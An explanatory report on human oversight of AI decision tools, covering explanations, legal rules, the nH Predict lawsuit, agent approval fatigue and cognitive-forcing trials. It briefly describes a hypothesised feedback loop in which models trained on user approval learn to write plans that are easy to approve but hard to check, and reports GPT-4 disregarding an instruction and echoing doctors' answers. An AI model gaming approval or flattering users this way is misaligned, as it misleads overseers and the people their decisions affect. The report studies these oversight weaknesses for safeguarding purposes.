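Suppose a benefits caseworker uses a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and each error she misses leads to an hour of work on an appeal. Redoing a case reveals any error, but it takes 20 minutes and saves her an average of only 3 minutes of appeal work, so she won't do it. Now suppose an explanation points her to the document behind the decision, so that she can check it in 2 minutes and catch 80% of errors. Checking then saves her an average of 2.4 minutes of appeal work, slightly more than the time it takes.

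*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues used to support their theory. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more often when better performance earned a reward. The paper cautions that the theory doesn't apply to every setting in which people work with AI.

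An older account, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), puts more weight on habit. It argues that people mostly make decisions by quick rules of thumb, and so don't analyse each explanation they receive. It cites five studies in which people given a wrong suggestion did worse on average than they would have without AI, even though the systems gave explanations. The two accounts are compatible, since relying on a rule of thumb saves effort, but they suggest different remedies. Making explanations easier to check should be enough if people are weighing whether checking is worth the effort, but if they are acting out of habit, something may have to interrupt them.

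The rule also implies that better AI makes people check less. If the caseworker's system were wrong only 1% of the time, a two-minute check would save her less than half a minute on average, and she would have no selfish reason to do it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that similarly concludes that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee a system as it becomes more reliable.

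L is the reviewer's loss from an error, not the loss to the person affected. A claimant who is wrongly refused benefits may go without income for months, while the caseworker loses an hour. An employer can narrow that gap by rewarding staff for catching errors, or widen it by rewarding something else.

Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. Many chose not to look at the explanation, and participants were more likely to skip it if their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

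This need not conflict with the finding that rewards make people use explanations, because the two rewards were for different things. A bonus for repayment gives a loan officer a strong reason to follow a good predictor of repayment, and an explanation might only make her feel guilty about following it. Chan concludes that organisations shouldn't leave the use of explanations entirely to individual choice when incentives favour ignoring them.

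Busy experts may also find that explanations aren't worth the effort of reading. Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), reviews research in which experts didn't engage with explanations because they found them frustrating and unhelpful. Some explanations were too technical, and others had little to do with the task. A list of SHAP values has both faults for a ward doctor, who can't verify that heart rate contributed 0.26 to a risk score and would rather know whether the patient is ill.

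### Probabilities, warnings and links to evidence

A stated probability is much quicker to read than an explanation. It is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers the system gives with 80% confidence are right. A doctor could then concentrate on the doubtful cases.

People don't use these numbers very well. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer if its top probability exceeded the next highest by a set margin, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it might do less well on new ones. Even so, the participants evidently missed useful information in the probabilities.

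Researchers interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describe the same pattern in their experiments, including one with fact-checkers who saw the AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. People consistently got less out of the AI than they would have by combining its estimates correctly with their own evidence. In the human resources study, when the AI's reliability was unclear, confidence scores helped participants rely on the AI appropriately but reduced their analytical reasoning, so some may have used the score instead of reading the CV.

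General warnings are even easier to give but seem to do less. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, gave people an AI ranking of job applicants. Participants who searched the applications more thoroughly chose better candidates, but explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change that relationship. Knowing that a ranking may be wrong does not help a recruiter work out which applicant to look at again.

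A link to source evidence does tell the doctor where to look. If software states that a patient's lactate has doubled and links to both test results, she can confirm it in seconds. By the cost-of-checking account, a link should work better than a longer explanation because it lowers C without asking her to trust the software's prose. Links work best for claims of fact. They can't show whether the doubled lactate caused the alert, which is a question of faithfulness, and they don't reveal evidence that the software left out. For example, a lawyer who checks every case cited in a draft will catch an invented one, but she won't find a contrary ruling that the draft omits.

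### Oversight and the need for explanations

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Most said it does not, largely because they saw the two as complementary. A reviewer who can't see the basis for a recommendation may have little choice but to rubber-stamp it.

The minority position is stronger than it sounds when the reviewer has her own evidence. A doctor who examines the patient can overrule an alert without knowing what caused it. In the innovation contest, all the screeners had the full application, and those who saw no reasons made better decisions than those who did.

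The majority's case is stronger when the reviewer can't easily examine the matter herself, as with a fraud score based on thousands of transactions. She then needs help examining the evidence. The experiments give little reason to think a fluent paragraph will provide that help, and somewhat more reason to favour an explanation whose steps she can check against the file.

An organisation can test whether its explanations help reviewers catch errors by giving them cases that include known errors, with and without explanations, and comparing how many they catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% of errors caught to 50%, the test would need nearly 400 errors in each group, about five times as many as each group saw in the puzzle experiment.

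## Human-in-the-loop review and the conditions it depends on

Regulators and companies often promise people that a human will check the system's work, which is simpler than offering an explanation. The usual term for this, "human in the loop", is vague. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level". A worker who labels training data would meet that definition, and so would a manager who could overrule a hiring recommendation but never has.

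### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human oversight arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no output takes effect without the person's contribution. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by default, but the person can prevent, change or override what it does.

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to draft letters refusing benefits. The agency could require a caseworker to approve each letter before it goes out, or it could send the letters at five o'clock unless she stops them. When she is off sick, the first arrangement sends no letters and the second sends all of them, including any that are wrong.

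The classification does not depend on how carefully the caseworker works. A caseworker who approves every letter without reading it is still a gate, and one who reads every letter closely but stops none is still a switch.

A reviewer's role depends on which decision is under review. The ward model sounds its alerts without anyone's approval, so a doctor who can override an alert is a switch. The same doctor is a gate for the treatment, which can't start without her. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to oversee it.

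A person can act as a switch at three different times:

- In synchronous oversight, she can step in before a particular output takes effect, as when the caseworker stops a letter at four o'clock.
- In asynchronous oversight, she looks at outputs after they have taken effect and changes how the system behaves in future. A weekly audit of letters already sent is an example.
- In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits in advance and revises them as she learns how the system behaves. The agency might bar the software from refusing any claim that involves a child.

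The first two differ in whether a mistake can be stopped before it reaches anyone, not in how much time passes. If the agency holds a week's letters until someone has looked through them, the oversight is still synchronous. Sometimes only the anticipatory form is practical. A driver can't overrule an emergency braking system in the fraction of a second before it acts, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

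Asynchronous and anticipatory oversight apply to the system rather than the individual case, so they are closer to testing and auditing than to review. When people say a human checks every output, they mean a gate or a synchronous switch.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can still make them in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, but it must then let that person request human intervention. Many lawyers read the article as requiring human approval before a decision takes effect. Baum and Laux object that the wording requires only that a person take part, which an employee who approves everything could satisfy. Regulators ask for more. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, says that human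 input has to be "meaningful", although Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

The 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling dealt with another way around Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. If only the lender's final answer counted as a decision, having a loan officer give that answer could take the whole process outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't assume that Article 22 stops applying because an employee signs off on the outcome.

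Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. This includes being able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and disregard, override or stop it. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each output, but when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

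Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a switch that somebody is prepared and able to use, and they argue that this can protect people better than a gate where the reviewer approves everything. That is right, but the two arrangements fail differently when staff are overloaded. Decisions wait in a queue if there is a gate, but all go through if there is only a switch. A claimant facing a wrongful refusal would usually prefer the queue, but a patient who needs an urgent alert would not.

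### Three assumptions about the reviewer

Anyone who relies on review of each output is assuming three things:

1. The reviewer can recognise the system's errors.
2. She has the information, time and authority to act on them.
3. She judges the case independently of the system.

If all three hold, she should correct many wrong outputs and leave most of the right ones alone.

The first assumption often comes from a belief that people and machines have complementary strengths, so combining them will provide both. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace this belief to a list of what people and machines each do well, which Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. Engineers called such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". On these lists, machines are better at routine and repetitive work, and people are better at improvising.

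Crootof and colleagues call it a trap to assume that combining a person with a machine combines their strengths. Adding a person changes the task and may produce the worst of both. The reviewer can slow the process down and make its results less consistent through her own biases, and the machine can produce output too fast for her to exercise the judgement she was hired for. Reviewing also requires staying alert for rare events, which people do badly. An organisation that buys software because it makes fewer mistakes than its staff still relies on those staff to find the software's mistakes.

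Wilson and colleagues describe a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI at the task, and worse where the AI was better. Because the comparison is with whichever was stronger, the survey doesn't show that people would have done better without AI. It does suggest that a reviewer helps most when she is good at the task herself, but organisations often bring in AI for tasks that their reviewers are not good at.

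The second assumption can fail even when the reviewer is highly skilled. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators uncovered the reactor core by mistake. Crootof and colleagues point out that the operators' instruments showed an open valve as closed, and that no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing initially blamed the pilots, although their training materials had not adequately described the automated flight-control system involved.

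Reviewers may also lack time. A lawsuit alleges that a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, a doctor took part in every denial but could not have read any of the files. Reviewers can lack authority as well. The German bank's loan consultants often knew that a rejection made no sense but could no longer change the decision.

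Independence is harder to observe. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement by other means. A radiologist who reads a scan before considering the software's marks probably could. They contrast this with an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has learned to assess risk as the system does. She may overrule it often, but she will tend to miss the same patients, so her agreement is weak evidence that the system is right.

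People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own, so some organisations ask professionals to record their own view first.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even a reviewer who catches half of all errors can make a system less accurate, because she will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

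e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she introduces. Suppose she corrects 50% of the system's errors and overrides 2% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases under a weaker and a stronger system.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
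| Errors she corrects | 250 | 50 |
| Errors she misses | 250 | 50 |
| Right outputs she wrongly overrides | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 440 (4.4%) | 248 (about 2.5%) |

Review slightly reduces the weaker system's errors but more than doubles the stronger system's, although the reviewer is equally skilled with both. With the stronger system, she has fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces errors only if the system's error rate, e, is greater than f / (c + f), which is about 3.8% here.

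The result depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer corrects (c) and the share of right outputs she wrongly overrides (f), which few organisations know. If she corrected only 30% of the weaker system's errors, review would raise the error rate from 5% to 5.4%. If she wrongly overrode only 0.2% of the stronger system's right outputs, review would cut its error rate from 1% to 0.7%. When a system is accurate, making reviewers more reluctant to overrule it can therefore help more than making them better at spotting errors. An agency could, for example, require reviewers to cite a specific fact in the file before overturning an output.

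The formula also counts all errors equally, though some often do much more harm than others. On the ward, a needless visit to the bedside takes two minutes, while a missed deterioration may be fatal, so a review that prevents a few missed deteriorations is well worth having even if it adds many needless visits. An organisation can build this into the procedure by having people review only one kind of output. If a doctor reviews only refusals of care, her mistakes in overriding the system can give care to someone who didn't qualify for it, but can't leave anyone without care.

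### The nH Predict litigation

UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, describes almost exactly that procedure, but patients and their families are suing the company because they say the process did not work that way. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital, including nursing home stays, and uses a program called nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the program compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need.

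The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care that patients still needed. The company calls the allegations unfounded and says that medical directors make its coverage decisions, using Medicare's criteria (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

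According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal directly with patients and nursing homes. They can approve coverage but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth, and by the company's account only they can issue a denial.

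The company describes nH Predict as a support tool that gives coordinators and nursing homes extra information for planning a patient's care. The company also says the medical director decides after individually reviewing the patient's clinical information. But a tool can influence a doctor who never looks at it. If a coordinator refers a case because the estimated number of days has run out, the doctor receives it as a stay that may have gone on too long.

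Coordinators may also have been under pressure to follow the estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A nurse working to that target would have little room for her own judgement.

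A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota treated this kind of evidence as central in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. UnitedHealth had argued that nothing before July 2019 was relevant because it did not use nH Predict until then. The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs need the earlier documents to show what changed.

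She also ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. But she refused to order disclosure of the source code, data and rules. That seems sensible for this dispute, because the code might show how the program arrived at 19 days for a given patient but not whether a doctor felt free to allow 30.

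Most of the important claims remain allegations. According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the plaintiffs say that patients who appeal overturn more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance. Social media posts have misreported the first figure as a "90% error rate" for the algorithm. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that nobody completes the process. If that is true, some reversals may reflect legal tactics more than the merits of the original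 decision.

The figures are still some evidence against the reviewers. If a doctor examined each of those 20 cases and the company or an outside body then reversed 18 of the decisions, it is reasonable to question how thorough the first examinations were.

The court also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using a new contractor, naviHealth, and a new program, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase alone doesn't establish which one caused it.

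Federal law has already barred most of the plaintiffs' claims, leaving a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The magistrate judge expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of a class of members. In August, the plaintiffs were still contesting whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

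A doctor who signs every denial is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, even if he never disagrees with a projection. A court may have to decide whether such a signature is what the company promised its members.

### When the system does the reviewer's own analysis

nH Predict produces a number, which a doctor can compare with a patient's chart. General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, write the kind of analysis that the professional would otherwise have written. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that has not yet been through peer review, argue that human review of such work is often incoherent.

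They argue that a narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, does a defined task with a known error rate. The officer decides whether the score makes sense given what she knows about the person, and she doesn't have to redo the calculation. But when a language model summarises a case file or assesses a threat, it takes over her part of the work. To find a mistake in the summary, she must already know what a correct one would say or work it out from the file, and in either case she didn't need the software. Police forces therefore can't have both the full saving in time and the full protection of human judgement.

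Suppose an officer takes 40 minutes to read a domestic abuse file and 20 minutes to summarise it. If software writes the summary in seconds, she could read only the summary, which takes 5 minutes and saves 55. She would then catch errors visible in the summary, such as a date that makes no sense, but she would not notice that the software had left out a threat to kill. She has to read the file to notice that, so the software saves her at most 20 minutes.

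The example supports much of the argument, but it shows that "incoherent" is too strong. Twenty minutes a file is a real saving. Links to the file would also let the officer confirm stated facts quickly, as with the patient's lactate results, though they would not reveal the missing threat.

Relins and Birks add that the fluency of AI writing makes review harder. Readers judge whether a colleague's conclusion is sound partly by the quality of the reasoning, but language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Because those experiments tested attempts to make models persuasive, not ordinary police summaries, they show a risk but not how often it occurs.

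Reserving careful review for high-stakes uses, as is often proposed, is difficult because nobody can tell from a document how much will depend on it. For example, a summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection.

Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where those would do the job, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can test it properly for specific police tasks. They doubt that anyone can yet measure the accuracy of open-ended writing, because there is no agreed standard for a correct summary. For some purposes, a rough standard seems achievable. A force could have experienced officers read a sample of files in full, list the facts that would affect a decision, and count how many are missing from the software's summaries. This would show whether officers can safely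 stop reading the files, though not whether the summaries are fair in tone.

### Approving what agents do

AI agents make review even harder because they act as well as write. An agent carries out a task in many steps without detailed instructions and chooses its own tools. It may edit files, send messages or spend money. Many agents stop before certain steps and proceed only if the user approves.

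The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person overseeing an agent has to pursue her own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to. The agent produces too much text, too fast, for her to read it all. After enough requests for approval, she develops what researchers call approval fatigue and stops paying attention to what she approves. In one study the paper cites, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

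The wider argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count approval as success, the model may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than easy to check.

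The claims about fatigue and overload fit what is known from other kinds of automation. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for lasting harm to users' thinking comes from developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Critics could say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions. That distinction is fair, but people may still learn which actions deserve a second look.

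The quality of human review depends heavily on how often the agent asks for approval. If it asks 200 times a day and the user spends 30 seconds on each request, she spends an hour and 40 minutes without examining anything properly. In the same time, she could spend 10 minutes on each of the 10 most consequential requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting requests in this way. Organisations would decide in advance what an agent may do alone, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related steps so that the user can review them together. However, this requires someone to predict which actions will be consequential, and agents are useful partly because nobody has to plan their steps.

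### Review as a shield for institutions

Organisations have reasons to appoint a reviewer even if she corrects nothing. Wilson and colleagues call this practice "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record. They draw on Ben Green, who found in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms assume, without evidence, that people can provide that oversight. He argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm. He thinks institutions should have to justify a system before they use it.

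Nominal human review can give a company a legal advantage. The Austrian phone customer could invoke the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision because no person had taken part in the assessment. If a company adds an employee to the process, it can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated, and the customer may lose the right even if the employee changes nothing. *SCHUFA* limits this tactic where the employee relies heavily on a score, but the customer would first have to find out how the company reached its decision.

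A reviewer can also take the blame for a system's failure. In 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues describe how control of the steering had passed to a different station without the crew realising. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

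### What a reviewer can add

Defenders of review can accept most of this and still want a person involved, partly because somebody should answer for the decision. A claimant can question a named caseworker, complain about her and appeal against her reasons. Holding the caseworker accountable is only fair if she could have decided otherwise, so an organisation that wants an accountable reviewer has to give her the time and authority that the second assumption requires.

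Review also has purposes other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and slowing down a process that moves too fast. Someone about to lose her benefits may reasonably want a person to hear her side, even if this makes the decision no more accurate. But a reviewer can make a decision feel legitimate without having given the case any thought. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state which role they intend the reviewer to play, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer is fulfilling it.

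The strongest reason to keep a professional involved is that professionals have information the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. The estimate is correct for most patients but badly wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a transfusion. A doctor who knows this from talking to the patient can improve the decision without understanding the model or outperforming it.

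A patient's wishes are rarely in the data. Of two patients with the same scan and the same risk score, one might accept a dangerous operation for a chance of walking again and the other might refuse it. Testing the software's accuracy cannot settle which treatment is right for each of them. This is a reason to give the decision to someone who has met the patient, but a weaker reason to give it to a reviewer who sees only the file.

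There is also some evidence that review reduces errors. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit cited by Crootof and colleagues found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. This is clearly better than the automated process, but review is a poor safeguard if 44% of the resulting fraud findings are still wrong.

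Better design of the review process might help more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They also suggest giving reviewers breaks and regular practice without AI, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when an output is approved. Some of these ideas come from industries with long experience of automation, such as transport and nuclear power, but their value for overseeing AI agents is largely untested. Monitoring reviewers also has a drawback, because an employer can use the same records to judge their performance.

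The cheapest of their proposals is to remove targets that penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the algorithm. If naviHealth did discipline coordinators for departing from the algorithm's projection by more than 1%, dropping that rule would have required no spending on software or training, and would probably have made coordinators more independent than any change to the software's interface.

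## Judging a case before seeing the AI's output and checking it afterwards

A coordinator who sees nH Predict's projection first may find it hard to think about the patient's stay in any other terms, even if she has no target to meet. Under case-level before-and-after review, the professional thinks about the case before seeing the AI's output and checks the output afterwards.

The "before" step can mean two things. One is framing the task. *AI Sandwich* (Learn & Work Ecosystem Library, 2026) describes a workflow of that name, in which people set and frame a task, an AI system does the analysis or produces a draft, and people then review, interpret and apply the result. The professional decides what to ask and within what limits, but does not commit to an answer beforehand.

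Another approach is for the professional to record her own answer before she sees the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and pushes the person to think about it. Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" are older examples from medicine.

On the hospital ward, the two versions differ from each other and from simply approving an output:

| Arrangement | Before the doctor sees the output | After she sees it |
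|---|---|---|
| Approving the output | Nothing | Accepts or dismisses the alert |
| Framing the case | Notes what would count as deterioration in this patient, and which treatments he would accept | Checks the alert against her notes |
| Answering first | Examines the patient and records a risk of, say, 10% | Compares the alert with her estimate and decides whether to change it |

Framing helps when the system would otherwise answer the wrong question. If a doctor has noted that a patient's blood pressure is always low, she can discount an alert triggered by low blood pressure. But framing does not give her an estimate of her own to compare with the alert, so she could frame the case well and still accept every alert. Answering before she sees the output gives her that estimate. Most of the research concerns answering first, and much less is known about whether framing improves decisions.

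### The argument for answering first

The argument has three steps:

1. An answer that the professional forms before seeing the output is independent of it.
2. If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement shows her where to look again.
3. She keeps practising the skill she needs to check the system.

Checking the AI's output can be very useful if the professional has first judged the case independently. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the system is right about 90, the doctor is right about 80, and their errors are independent. They agree about 74 patients and are right about 72 of those (97%). If she looks again only at the 26 disagreements, she will re-examine 8 of the system's 10 errors. If she had seen the output first and accepted it, there would have been no disagreements to help her find the errors.

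Answering before seeing the AI's output doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If the doctor and the system came to make mostly the same mistakes, each would catch fewer of the other's, even if both were as accurate as before.

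| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the system right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 97% | 91% |
| System errors that a disagreement reveals | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a doctor makes the same errors it does, her agreement adds almost nothing to the 90% chance that its answer is right. Judging the case before seeing the output stops her from copying the system, but it can't remove the errors they share. To estimate how many errors they share, a hospital can give doctors and the system the same past cases and count the ones both get wrong.

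### When the AI has already influenced the case

A doctor who waits for an alert can't judge the case before seeing the AI's output, because the alert is the output. Once it sounds, she knows that the patient's risk is about 30% instead of the usual 5%. To judge independently, she has to assess patients before any alert, for instance on the morning round. She would then also have assessed the 865 patients with no alert, including the ten whom the model misses. But recording an estimate for all 1,000 patients takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each, while visiting the 135 flagged patients for two minutes each takes four and a half hours.

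Radiologists have a similar problem. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that some AI tools alert them to images that need urgent attention. A radiologist who opens the scan at the top of the queue already knows roughly what the software found, even if the screen hides the details.

In interviews quoted in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, one clinician didn't want triage software that "clutters my 'hot list' with junk". Participants saw more promise in software that checks scans in the background after a person has read them. The radiologist's reading is then independent, and the software needs to interrupt her only when its result differs from hers. But without triage, an urgent scan may wait longer, so a hospital has to choose between treating the sickest patients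 sooner and getting a more independent reading.

The AI's answer can also depend on the professional's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some used the AI from the start, while others answered first and then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but it evidently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% when it had not.

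A doctor who reads such a list may think a second opinion has confirmed hers, when the AI has largely repeated her own. A simple remedy is for the software to analyse the case before the doctor types anything and hide the result until she has recorded her answer.

### A trial with heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps doctors when the system starts to fail. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that the researchers had scripted. Half saw the advice before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave an answer, then saw the advice and could change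 their answer.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Over four blocks of ten sounds, they lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the advice got 52% right and those who saw the advice first got 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

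There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so any participant who disagreed with it was right. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's output could have done better by ignoring it, because their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout the experiment. Instead, they changed correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, and sooner than their trust in the system, although those answers were no less accurate. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

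Given what the researchers had told them, it made sense to defer to the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in about 86% of their disagreements. But the number of disagreements should have alerted her. At those rates, she would expect to disagree with the AI on about two in every ten sounds, but in the last block she would have disagreed on eight. People are bad at keeping such a count while they concentrate on individual cases, and software could easily keep it for them.

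The trial gives good reason to doubt that answering first protects people from a failing system, but only weak evidence that it does harm. Each block had ten sounds, and individual scores varied widely. The gap in the last block was 13 points, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of about −2 to 27. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. Real systems may also fail more gradually than the one in the trial, and a doctor on a ward can examine the patient and read the chart.

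Cognitive forcing has failed elsewhere too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which it did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Experiments in which forcing helped

The best-known positive result comes from *To Trust or to Think*, which tested 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

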